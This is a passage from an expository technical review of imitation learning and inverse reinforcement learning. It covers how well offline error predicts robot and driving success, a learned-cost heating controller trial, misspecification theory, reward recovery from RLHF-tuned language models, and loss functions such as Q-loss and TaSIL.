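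That measure predicted driving performance less well on harder routes. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 driving policies on longer simulated routes with more complex traffic, and scored them on distance completed and infractions. The alternative measure had a correlation of 0.56 with this score. Giving more weight to errors where the network was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. On small real vehicles, the weighted error also tracked driving performance best in short staged tests, but a plain average of the errors tracked it more closely on a longer outdoor route.

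Engineers also use offline error to choose among checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran every checkpoint of their policies in simulation. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the training loss computed on held-out recordings, had a success rate 10% to 100% below the best checkpoint's. When a robot arm had to place a square nut on a rod, the best checkpoints succeeded 80.7% of the time and the lowest-loss checkpoints succeeded 2.7% of the time, even though the researchers had set aside 30% of the recordings for validation. The loss reached its minimum early in training, but the success rate kept rising long afterwards.

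In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) ranked 12 checkpoints from each of 10 training runs on eight simulated manipulation tasks. The ranking by squared action error on held-out demonstrations had a correlation of −0.22 with the ranking by success, which is slightly worse than a random order, although the uncertainty range includes zero. The ranking by validation loss had a correlation of 0.52 with the ranking by success.

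Their own score, which also needs only recordings, gave 0.83. Each predicted action gets a mark from 0 to 1, with full marks if its deviation is within the range found in successful recordings at similar states. Each mark is then multiplied by all the earlier ones, so a large deviation lowers every later mark. Marks of 1, 1, 0.2, 1 and 1 become 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, with an average of 0.52. If the same deviation comes at the last step, the average is 0.84. A plain average of the errors would treat the two cases alike, even though a robot that drops a cup at the third step will never reach the recorded states used to test its fourth and fifth actions.

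### Four policies on a real robot arm

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared offline error with performance on a physical robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball placed with two red ones and drop it in a basket. The learners were again policies, of four kinds. ACT predicts a sequence of actions directly, while Diffusion Policy refines random noise into one. SmolVLA and π0.5 also turn noise into actions, but their networks were pretrained on other robot data.

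Cowling scored 82 checkpoints on 25 demonstrations and compared the scores with 930 runs of the arm. The policies came from Cowling's earlier study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which had set aside the 25 demonstrations for this purpose. The action error was the average difference between predicted and demonstrated joint commands over the steps the robot would execute before planning again.

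Within each kind of policy, lower error was associated with more success. But more training demonstrations also lower the error and raise success, so Cowling simulated how strong the correlation would be if success depended only on the number of demonstrations. Diffusion Policy appears twice in the table because Cowling also trained it on recordings trimmed to remove the idle period before the demonstrator first moved.

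| Policy | Correlation between error and success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among checkpoints with equal numbers of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

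The second and third columns are nearly the same, so Cowling could learn little from the action error beyond how much data each policy had seen. None of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that no relationship exists. Most checkpoints had only ten runs, so each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points.

Across the five rows, policies with lower error almost always succeeded less often. For policies trained on 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs.

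Part of this reversal comes from how Cowling measured the error. Predictions get worse further into the future, and the policies plan different distances ahead. The error covers 100 steps for ACT, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and only 24 for Diffusion Policy, which lowers Diffusion Policy's error for reasons unrelated to skill. The sample is also small. With only five policies, a correlation this strong in either direction would appear about 8% of the time even if error and success were unrelated. The 3 successes in 110 runs are more convincing than the correlation because they show that a policy with very low error can still fail almost every time.

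### Policies that never start

The arm never left its resting position in 96% of untrimmed Diffusion Policy's runs and 47% of SmolVLA's. This failure never occurred with ACT or π0.5, and held-out demonstrations cannot contain it because the demonstrator always moved.

A policy can have a low error on recordings and still fail every time on the robot. If it copied the demonstrator perfectly while the arm was moving but held still whenever the arm was at rest, it would never start moving. The held-out recordings averaged about 535 frames. With an error measured over 24 steps, this policy would make mistakes only in the 24 or so frames before the first movement, less than 5% of an average recording. It would get the earlier idle frames exactly right because the demonstrator was holding still too.

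The results of trimming the idle period from the training data support this explanation. In matched comparisons, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 2 of 40 runs before trimming and 34 of 70 after. Its held-out error looked slightly worse after trimming, but the two versions were tested on different held-out frames, so their errors are not directly comparable.

Lighting also contributed. The room was dimmer during the tests than during the recordings. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 2 of 50 runs in dim light and in 16 of 50 with the same checkpoints in brighter light. A held-out set recorded under the training conditions cannot reveal this kind of sensitivity either.

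The action error predicted success much better once the arm had started moving. For SmolVLA, the error's correlation was only −0.18 with how often the arm started, but −0.81 with success among the runs that did start. These checkpoints also differ in how many demonstrations they saw, so the amount of data could again explain some of the relationship. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow the fairest comparison between policies, because Cowling measured both over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were similar, at 4.98 for SmolVLA and 5.11 for π0.5. SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of all runs and π0.5 in 73%, but among runs that started, they succeeded in 71% and 73%.

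The action error also did not reflect large differences between policies trained with different random seeds. Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs, while their errors differed by about 1%. Cowling recommends reporting failures to start separately from other failures. It might also be possible to check for them offline by showing a policy the opening frames of a recording and computing whether its actions would move the arm within a second, but Cowling has not yet tried this.

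### The same error with very different success rates

In robot chess, models with nearly equal offline errors had very different success rates. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained π0.5 to pick up a chess king and move it between two named squares. The learner was again a policy, and they compared offline error with success rate in a simulator, where each model made 1,000 attempts.

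Five models were trained on sets of between 100 and 10,000 demonstrations. After about 79,000 training updates, all five had an action error between 22 and 24 mm, but their success rates ranged from 8% to 48%. An engineer looking only at the error would have had almost no reason to prefer one model over another.

Kripner and Straka measured the errors and success rates on different versions of each network. They measured the error on checkpoints from training at a constant learning rate. Before measuring success, they trained each model a little further while reducing the learning rate to zero. In a longer run with 10,000 demonstrations, this extra step raised success from 29% to 60%.

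An error of 22 mm is large for this task, because the squares on the real board are 31 mm wide and a grasp only a few millimetres off centre topples the king. A policy that was 22 mm off at the moment of grasping would almost never succeed, so most of the average error probably comes from less critical parts of the move. The scripted demonstrator also varied its speed and path at random. No policy could predict that variation, so it may set a minimum action error without limiting success.

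Validation loss was also misleading, because it rose as the policy improved. With 100 demonstrations, it was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the policy never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the policy's success rate had reached 10%. Cowling saw the same pattern in Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, whose validation loss rose two- to fivefold during training while their action errors stayed level or fell by up to 29%.

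Cowling's explanation is that these policies learn to remove noise that the training process adds to demonstrations. After long training, they pull any noisy input towards actions they have memorised. On an unfamiliar recording, this makes many of the individual noise-removal steps less accurate, even as the final action improves. Cowling therefore recommends using the action error rather than the loss to decide when to stop training such policies. But Kim and colleagues found that the loss ranked checkpoints better than the squared action error, so neither measure is a safe choice in general.

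### A learned cost in an occupied house

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested a controller with a learned cost on the heat pump of a house in Indiana for a month in early 2025. The controller had learned a model of the house and the weights of a quadratic cost from recordings of the existing thermostat control, without a simulator.

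The team first planned to use Gnu-RL, a building controller based on differentiable MPC. They found it "unworkable due to practical limitations" and had to modify it heavily to make it run stably. They do not single out one cause. Gnu-RL fits a general linear model whose parameters have no direct physical meaning, and an engineer has to set its cost weights by hand. The replacement, Ibex-RL, uses a simple thermal model with parameters such as insulation and heat storage, and learns the cost weights from data.

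At each hour, Ibex-RL plans the power of the heat pump and of a backup electric heater over the next 24 hours. Its training minimised an imitation loss with two terms:

L = average of (x(t+1) − x*(t+1))² + λ‖u(t) − u*(t)‖²

Here x is the recorded indoor temperature and u the recorded heating power, while x* is the temperature the learner predicts and u* the heating power it plans. The researchers tried six training settings and chose the one with the lowest action error, 0.11 kW. This was a close match, since the ordinary thermostat control used an average of about 3.9 kW on one cold day. With that setting, the error in predicting the next hour's temperature was 0.64 °C. Some other settings predicted the temperature better but seemed to badly underestimate how much the heating warmed the house. According to Mulayim and colleagues, earlier work on Gnu-RL and Ibex-RL also found that fitting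 the model to temperatures alone improved its predictions but made control worse.

Imitation reproduced one useful behaviour of the existing control, avoiding the inefficient backup heater. But it put almost no weight on indoor temperature, and the controller kept the house quite cold on its first day. Ibex-RL continued to learn during the trial from a reward the researchers had specified, and within a day the temperature weight rose from about 0 to 1. The model of the house was also poor. After imitation, sunshine had almost no effect on indoor temperature in the model, and by the end of the month the model implied that sunshine cooled the house.

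Mulayim and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to a conflict between learning how a house responds to heating and learning to imitate its thermostat. Recordings in which the temperature changes a lot help in learning the house's response, but the thermostat had mostly held the temperature constant. Deliberately varying it would have changed the behaviour the controller was supposed to imitate. The team prioritised imitation and knowingly deployed an imperfect model.

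The controller also could not carry out its plans exactly. It planned heating power, but the thermostat accepted only a target temperature, in steps of half a degree. The thermostat had its own sensor in a different place and often switched the heating off early. The controller then learned from data in which the actual power differed from the planned power.

Over the month, Ibex-RL used 20.9% less energy than the ordinary control, after adjustment for outdoor temperature, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. Much of this saving came from keeping the house cooler. The indoor temperature averaged 18.3 °C, compared with 19.9 °C under the ordinary control and the 19.5 °C that the occupants had requested on average. After adjustment for both outdoor and indoor temperature, the saving was 8.0%. An MPC that engineers had tuned by hand saved 18.1% after adjustment for outdoor temperature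 alone and 11.3% after both adjustments. It also kept the house warmer than Ibex-RL did, though the difference in energy savings between the two was not statistically significant.

The occupants reported discomfort three times, once on the second day and twice in mid-February, when the house was at the 18 °C they had requested for that time. By a standard formula, an average of about 14% of people would have been dissatisfied with the temperatures under Ibex-RL, compared with 7% under the ordinary control. Practitioners usually accept up to 10%.

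Mulayim and colleagues do not blame the imitation loss for the cold start, and the trial could not have isolated the loss's effect, because the house model was wrong, the thermostat changed the planned actions, and the cost weights began to change on the first day. The energy saving came from a controller that started from imitation and then kept learning, so it is weak evidence of how the original learned cost would have performed over a month.

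## Demonstrators that do not minimise the assumed cost

Fitting returns a cost even when none of the costs the learner considers can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator applies u = −0.3x to the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), and the learner considers only costs of the form q x² + u² with q above 0. The optimal gain for these costs is never below about 0.367, so none of them reproduces the demonstrator's gain of 0.3, although a cost with a cross term would. As the fit improves, q approaches zero and the gain approaches 0.367.

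The fitted controller's mean squared action error on the demonstrator's states is only about 0.0002 over 100 steps from x = 1. But the fitted controller brings the deviation below 1% of its starting value in 26 steps, while the demonstrator takes 44. The faster response may be a problem if, for example, the engineer chose the slower one to protect equipment downstream.

The learned cost is more misleading than the fitted controller's behaviour. With q near zero, it implies that the demonstrator minimises only effort, yet the demonstrator uses more effort than the fitted controller. If the plant then changed so that deviations shrank by 5% a step on their own, a controller that minimises effort alone would do nothing, whereas u = −0.3x would shrink the deviation by 35% a step.

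The recordings in this example are exact, so more of them would not help. One warning sign is a weight at the edge of its allowed range. If the engineer lets q be negative, another is a negative fitted value, such as the −0.027 found earlier for this gain.

### Where existing controllers depart from the assumptions

Many controllers have memory. Suppose a constant push of 0.1 acts on the scalar plant. A PI controller accumulates past deviations until the state settles at zero and the action at −0.1. A learner given only the current state gets an action of −0.1 with no deviation to explain it. The cost 0.56x² + (u + 0.1)² fits perfectly, but it treats −0.1 as the ideal action. If the push rises to 0.3, the PI controller brings the state back to zero, but the learner's controller, u = −0.7x − 0.1, lets it settle at 0.4. Even a planner that accounts for the new push lets the state settle at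 about −0.07, because the learned cost still penalises actions that differ from −0.1. The learner can avoid this by including the accumulated deviation in its state.

A thermostat that switches on below 19 degrees and off above 21 also has memory. At 20 degrees it may be heating or not, depending on which limit it reached last. A maximum-entropy learner given only the temperature would rate heating and not heating at 20 degrees as almost equally good. Its controller might then switch at random every minute or two, while the thermostat switches every 20 minutes to reduce wear on the equipment.

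Saturation makes a demonstrator look reluctant to act. In a 2017 essay on misspecified IRL, Steinhardt and Evans warn that a learner may infer a strong dislike of an action that the demonstrator was unable to take. Suppose the demonstrator follows u = −0.7x, but its actuator cannot exceed 0.5. Starting from x = 2, it applies −0.5 seven times before the deviation is small enough for the rule's output to fall within the limit. A learner that does not know about the limit finds a best-fitting gain of about 0.32. This is again below 0.367, so the fitted q is zero. At x = 0.5, where the limit has no effect, the learner's controller applies −0.18 instead of the demonstrator's −0.35.

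The demonstrator may also use information that the learner lacks, or lack information that the learner has. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer a liking for walks. In a control system, the demonstrator might measure each push d in time to cancel it, and so apply −0.7x − d. If the pushes at state x average 0.2x, a learner that sees only x estimates a gain of 0.9. It then infers q = 1.92 instead of 0.56, more than tripling the apparent cost of deviation.

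Some controllers follow rules that nobody derived from a cost. Suppose an operator always applies a correction of 0.3 when the deviation x exceeds 0.1. Near x = 0.4 this is equivalent to a gain of 0.75, which gives q ≈ 0.77. Near x = 0.8 it is equivalent to a gain of 0.375, which gives q ≈ 0.005. The fitted cost therefore depends mostly on which states were recorded.

Finally, the learned cost can compensate for errors in the learner's plant model. As seen earlier, a learner that assumes 10% growth instead of 20% can reproduce the gain of 0.7 with q = 0.98. If an engineer later corrects the model but keeps the cost, the gain becomes 0.79. The demonstrator's model may be wrong too. An MPC that minimises 0.56x² + u² but assumes 10% growth has a gain of about 0.61. From that gain, a learner with the correct model would infer q ≈ 0.29, while a learner that also assumes 10% growth would recover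 the MPC's actual value of 0.56.

### Signals that accompany an action without causing it

Giving the learner more inputs can solve the memory problem but create another. If the thermostat heats for 20 minutes and then rests for 20, a policy that repeats the previous minute's action matches the thermostat 95% of the time. But it never switches, so the house keeps heating up or cooling down.

The same can happen on the scalar plant. Under u = −0.7x the state halves at each step, so each action is half the previous one. After the first step, the policy u(t) = 0.5u(t−1) matches every recorded action without using the state. If a push then moves the state by 0.01, this policy does not correct for it, and the deviation grows to about 0.38 after 20 steps. IRL can fail in the same way, because the cost (u(t) − 0.5u(t−1))² also fits these recordings perfectly.

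*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A learner that sees the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the learner brakes.

They tested this by adding the previous action to the input in several simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, the extra input lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also the score in play. They also cite earlier results from a driving simulation. A policy that saw the car's past positions had a lower held-out error than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989), but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

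Their remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of the inputs, then find the subset that includes only the causes of the demonstrator's actions. To find it, the learner needs more than the recordings: it must either ask the demonstrator what to do in states where the subsets disagree, or run the different policies and compare their rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need neither the demonstrator's answers nor the rewards, because they choose the system's starting state instead. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes an input that influences the demonstrator.

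If the engineer knows that the previous action is the misleading signal, recordings alone may be enough. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) proposes a method for this case that never runs the learner during training. The general problem remains open. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each kind of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, unless the demonstrator can be asked, which is expensive, and nobody has shown that a fix for one kind works for another. The paper also notes that some researchers instead blame the feedback between the learner's actions and its later inputs.

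Learned rewards can also rely on misleading signals. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which this happened even when researchers learned the rewards from many comparisons between trajectories.

### Separating goals from irrationality

Human demonstrators often plan badly. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes she plans well, apart from random mistakes, assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the learner treats her behaviour as random, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A learner that models the human tendency to overweight immediate costs never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

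A wrong goal may also predict behaviour almost perfectly. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something on day 100, a learner that infers that the person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. Steinhardt and Evans argue that a learner that inferred the real goal would not always predict the details of the work better. For many years, for example, language models that used only the preceding words predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, even though linguists had good reason to think the structure was real.

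It may seem that a learner could avoid such errors by inferring the demonstrator's way of planning along with its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. Any goal is consistent with any behaviour, given a suitable way of planning. Here are four explanations of u = −0.7x:

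| Supposed goal | Supposed way of planning |
|---|---|
| Keep 0.56x² + u² low | Always finds the best plan |
| Make 0.56x² + u² high | Always chooses the worst plan for its goal |
| None | Applies −0.7x whatever the goal |
| Avoid any departure from −0.7x | Considers only the present step |

All four explanations predict the same action in every state. The top two also predict the same actions on every other plant, so testing the demonstrator in new environments cannot tell them apart. If an engineer accepted the second explanation and built a competent controller for that goal, the controller would drive the state away from its target.

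Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation:

1. Any goal and way of planning that explain the behaviour can be used to compute it. The explanation therefore cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
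2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into an explanation like one of the last two in the table. Those explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing both the goal and the planning takes almost no extra code, so simplicity cannot rule out the opposite goal either.

They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of human goals is more complex than these degenerate explanations. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and may change their minds.

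Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They consider such a language unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. Another objection is that people constantly infer each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions will be enough, and they describe an attempt to learn the way of planning, starting from near-rational behaviour, as promising.

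Engineers usually have this kind of outside knowledge about an industrial controller. If the manual describes it as an MPC, they can rule out the last three explanations without any recordings. This is harder when the demonstrator is a human operator or a neural network.

### How small errors can produce the wrong reward

Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that the demonstrator is either optimal or random in a specific way. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) examine what happens when this assumption is wrong, given unlimited data. They find that methods that assume an optimal demonstrator have no guarantee under any misspecification.

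The Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, is more robust. A learner that assumes it still finds a reward with the right optimal policy if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The learned reward is only sure to rank all policies correctly if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, though the learner may be wrong about how random the demonstrator is. The learner can make the same error under the maximum causal entropy model, whose overall robustness Skalse and Abate place between that of the other two.

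None of these models guarantees the right optimal policy if the learner has the wrong plant model or discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that any error in either, however small, can lead to a reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a small error of this kind would lead to a similar reward.

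Potential shaping explains the result for the discount factor. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.91. The learner cannot distinguish the true reward from one with an added term 0.91Φ(x(t+1)) − Φ(x(t)). Under the true discount factor, the part 0.90Φ(x(t+1)) − Φ(x(t)) does not change which behaviour is optimal, but the remaining 0.01Φ(x(t+1)) can. If Φ is 1,000 in one room and zero elsewhere, the remainder adds a reward of 10 for every step that ends in that room, which could outweigh the true reward.

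Skalse and Abate also prove that almost opposite rewards can produce almost identical behaviour under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. For example, a Boltzmann robot turns left 50.025% of the time if it values left 0.001 more than right, and 49.975% of the time if it values right 0.001 more than left. As in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, a tiny error in measuring the behaviour could reverse the inferred preference. A new robot that maximised the learned reward would then always turn the wrong way.

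These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards may exclude them. With costs of the form q x² + u², the learner cannot add an arbitrary potential. In the earlier example, assuming 10% growth instead of 20% raised q by 75%, but using that cost with the correct model raised the gain by only 13%. However, the restriction helps only if the allowed costs include the true one, and the demonstrator with a gain of 0.3 is an example of what can happen when they do not.

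### Language models as demonstrators

Researchers have recently applied IRL to language models. Developers often tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that a separate reward model scores highly. The researchers tune a model with a known reward, try to recover that reward from the model's replies, and compare the two. Most of these studies score each reply as a whole, so they do not test how errors grow over a sequence of actions.

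In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had tuned to produce less toxic text. They looked for a reward function that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin. The learned function classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. But they trained it on sentences already labelled toxic or non-toxic, so these figures mainly measure how well it learned to recognise toxicity.

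They then used the recovered rewards to tune the original models again. The table gives the probability of a toxic reply to a standard set of prompts. The poor rewards came from models that RLHF had trained badly.

| Model | Before RLHF | RLHF with the true reward | RLHF with a good recovered reward | RLHF with a poor recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% | 16.51% |
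| 410 million parameters | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% | 23.60% |

The recovered reward worked about as well as the true one for the smaller model. The larger model is a weak test, because even the true reward barely changed its behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight rewards that classified text about equally well but gave quite different scores. They consider this variety useful because a developer can choose among the rewards, but it also means that we cannot tell from accuracy alone which reward the model was trained on.

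*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on pairs of replies that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and reports that doing so recovers the reward for reducing toxicity better than earlier IRL methods.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimated a probability distribution over rewards and updated it in five rounds, each with new data. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. For helpfulness, a subtler goal than avoiding toxicity, the recovered reward was higher for the tuned model's reply in only about 73% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

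Tuning a model with the first round's reward produced repetitive, broken text that avoided toxic words but made little sense. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. In a separate comparison, fitting the data in five rounds gave similar accuracy to fitting it in one, but a much narrower distribution. Bou and colleagues take a narrower distribution as evidence that the reward is less ambiguous. A narrower distribution does not show that the assumptions are right, since the learner that misjudged Alice was also very confident.

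Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed comparison in *IR³*. They tuned Llama-2-7B separately with each of five known rewards. Their method learns a reward that picks out the tuned model's reply from among several by the original model. The recovered rewards agreed with the true ones on 84% to 88% of pairs.

They then tuned the original model with the recovered reward and compared the result with two simpler methods. One fine-tunes the original model on the tuned model's replies, much like behaviour cloning. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it to favour those replies over its own without learning a separate reward. Another language model, GPT-4, judged the results against the tuned model, so a score of 50% means it rated the two equally.

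| Method | Score under the true reward | Win rate against the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Fine-tuning on replies | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| IRL | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Tuned model | 4.55 | 50.0% |

IRL did much better than fine-tuning on the replies, but DPO did slightly better than IRL. So a developer who only wants to copy the behaviour has little reason to use IRL here. Beigi and colleagues want the reward so they can look for unintended incentives in it.

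The test was also unusually favourable to IRL. RLHF usually rewards high-scoring replies and penalises departures from the original model, and the ideal result of such training has exactly the mathematical form that Beigi and colleagues' method assumes. They also used the same original model and training settings. The results therefore show that IRL can recover a useful reward when its assumptions nearly hold, but not how well it would work on a model whose training did not fit them.

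## Training on feedback, stability and rollouts

An ordinary imitation loss gives equal weight to action errors of the same size, and it measures them only in states the demonstrator visited. Researchers have tried to fix both faults by changing what the learner optimises. Every fix needs something besides recordings of the demonstrator, such as a plant model, answers from the demonstrator or runs of the learner itself.

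### Weighting errors by their consequences

When the demonstrator is an MPC, its cost function is already known and can replace the distance between actions. Ghezzi, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss*, train a neural network this way. For each state, they fix the first action of the plan at the network's output and let the MPC solver choose the rest. The total cost of that plan is the Q-loss:

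Q(x, u) = c(x, u) + the smallest cost of the remaining plan

The solver also returns a multiplier for the constraint that fixes the first action. This multiplier is the derivative of Q with respect to u, which is needed to train the network.

The earlier limits of 0.5 on the action and 3 on the state make the difference between the two losses clear. At x = 2.45 the demonstrator applies −0.5, and the state falls to 2.44 and keeps falling. If the learner applies −0.4, the state rises to 2.54. From there even the largest action cannot stop the growth, and the state passes 3 about 15 steps after the mistake. The same error of 0.1 at x = 0.5 adds only 0.024 to the total cost. The squared action error is 0.01 in both cases, but a Q-loss with a 20-step plan would heavily penalise the error at x = 2.45. With a ten-step plan it could miss the violation, unless the MPC also had a suitable cost or constraint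 on the final state.

Ghezzi and colleagues tested the loss on a simulated cart balancing a pole. They also derived a version that needs less computation, the Gauss–Newton Q-loss, which replaces the planning problem with a convex quadratic approximation around the MPC's own plan. The table gives the share of runs that broke a limit. Its first column gives the size of the region the starting states came from, as a fraction of the allowed range.

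| Starting region | Squared action error | Exact Q-loss | Gauss–Newton Q-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 22.5% | 9.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.4 | 29.9% | 14.7% | 15.4% |

Policies trained with the three losses had similar average costs, all higher than the MPC's. These estimates leave out the most extreme 1% of runs, or 10% for the largest region, to limit the effect of runs in which a policy failed to stabilise the pole. They are therefore a poor measure of how often the policies failed completely. Training was much slower with the Q-loss, at about 4 batches a second for the exact version and 15 for the approximation, compared with 152 for the squared error.

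The Q-loss has a blind spot of its own, because it assumes that every action after the first will be optimal. On the scalar plant without limits,

Q(x, u) = 1.4x² + 2.4(u + 0.7x)²

so it ranks policies exactly as the squared action error does. Gains of 0.1 and 1.3 get the same score, although the first lets the deviation grow by 10% a step and the second almost removes it in one. The Q-loss counts the cost of one weak correction but not of repeating it. Ghezzi and colleagues reduced this problem by training partly on states that the learner had reached in simulation.

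If the demonstrator's cost is unknown, an engineer could use one recovered by IRL, but any error in that cost would carry over into the Q-loss.

### Matching slopes as well as actions

On the scalar plant, the policy u = −Kx has slope −K, so a learner that matches the slope also matches the gain. Matching the slope helps most when the demonstrator controls the plant well. The earlier learner that applied no control had a tiny action error, but its slope was wrong by 0.7 in every state.

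Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, add such differences to the behaviour-cloning loss. TaSIL stands for Taylor series imitation learning, and its simplest version is

L = average of |π(xᵢ) − uᵢ| + λ |π′(xᵢ) − π′_E(xᵢ)|

where π′_E is the slope of the demonstrator's policy and λ sets how much slopes count. In larger systems the slope becomes a matrix of derivatives, and the loss can also include second and higher derivatives.

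To see what matching the slope guarantees, suppose the learner's action error is at most e₀ on the demonstrator's states and its slope error is at most e₁. At a distance d from the demonstrator's path, a linear learner's action error is at most e₀ + e₁d. With a gain of 0.7 the demonstrator halves old deviations at each step, so a persistent action error can move the state by at most twice its size. Therefore

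d ≤ 2(e₀ + e₁d), which gives d ≤ 2e₀ / (1 − 2e₁)

as long as e₁ is below 0.5. A gain within 0.5 of 0.7 is above 0.2, which is the stability limit. The earlier demonstrator with a gain of 0.3 recovers more slowly, and a persistent error can move its state by ten times the error's size. The slope error must then stay below 0.1. The imitator with a gain of 0.19 missed by 0.11, and it was unstable.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove a general version for nonlinear plants. The number of derivatives the learner must match depends on how strongly the demonstrator's loop suppresses small action errors. If the effect of these errors on the state shrinks faster than the errors themselves, ordinary behaviour cloning is enough. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the errors, as in every stable linear loop, their theorem requires the learner to match the first derivative too. Less robust demonstrators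 require matching more derivatives.

Derivatives can also distinguish the two plants that Simchowitz and colleagues used to prove exponential error growth. The derivative with respect to y shows whether the demonstrator responds with −1.4y or 0.9y, even if every recording has y = 0.

In simulations of walking and running robots, cloning with first derivatives nearly matched or beat standard DAgger, which queries the demonstrator during training. The methods were compared by number of recordings, but each recording used for cloning with derivatives contained far more information than usual. The humanoid has 376 state variables and 17 actions, so each recorded step came with 6,392 derivatives. The demonstrators were neural networks, whose derivatives software can compute automatically. For other controllers, an engineer can query the action at slightly different states and divide the change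 in action by the change in state. Pfrommer and colleagues report that such estimates worked about as well. A human demonstrator cannot answer these queries precisely enough. The method is also poorly suited to thermostats, because a thermostat's policy is flat except where it jumps.

A policy that closely matches the demonstrator can still fail when conditions change or when the demonstrated path is unsafe. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, show both problems in a drone simulation. A standard TaSIL policy followed the demonstrated circle well until they added unknown disturbances, and it entered a forbidden region even without disturbances. An extra controller that estimates and cancels disturbances kept the drone nearer the circle but not out of the forbidden region. The drone stayed out only when they also trained the policy on nearby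 states and penalised predicted steps that came too close to a limit. They chose the safety margin by trial and error, so the result does not guarantee safety.

### Building stability into the learner

An engineer who knows the plant can rule out unstable controllers. For the scalar plant, this means fitting K subject to 0.2 < K < 2.2. In larger systems, the stabilising gains do not form a convex set, which makes the constrained fit harder.

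Havens and Hu (2021), in *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*, use a standard change of variables. With the sign convention u = −Kx, a gain stabilises the plant if there is a positive-definite matrix P for which xᵀPx falls at every step. In terms of M = P⁻¹ and L = KP⁻¹, this condition becomes

[ M, AM − BL ; (AM − BL)ᵀ, M ] ≻ 0

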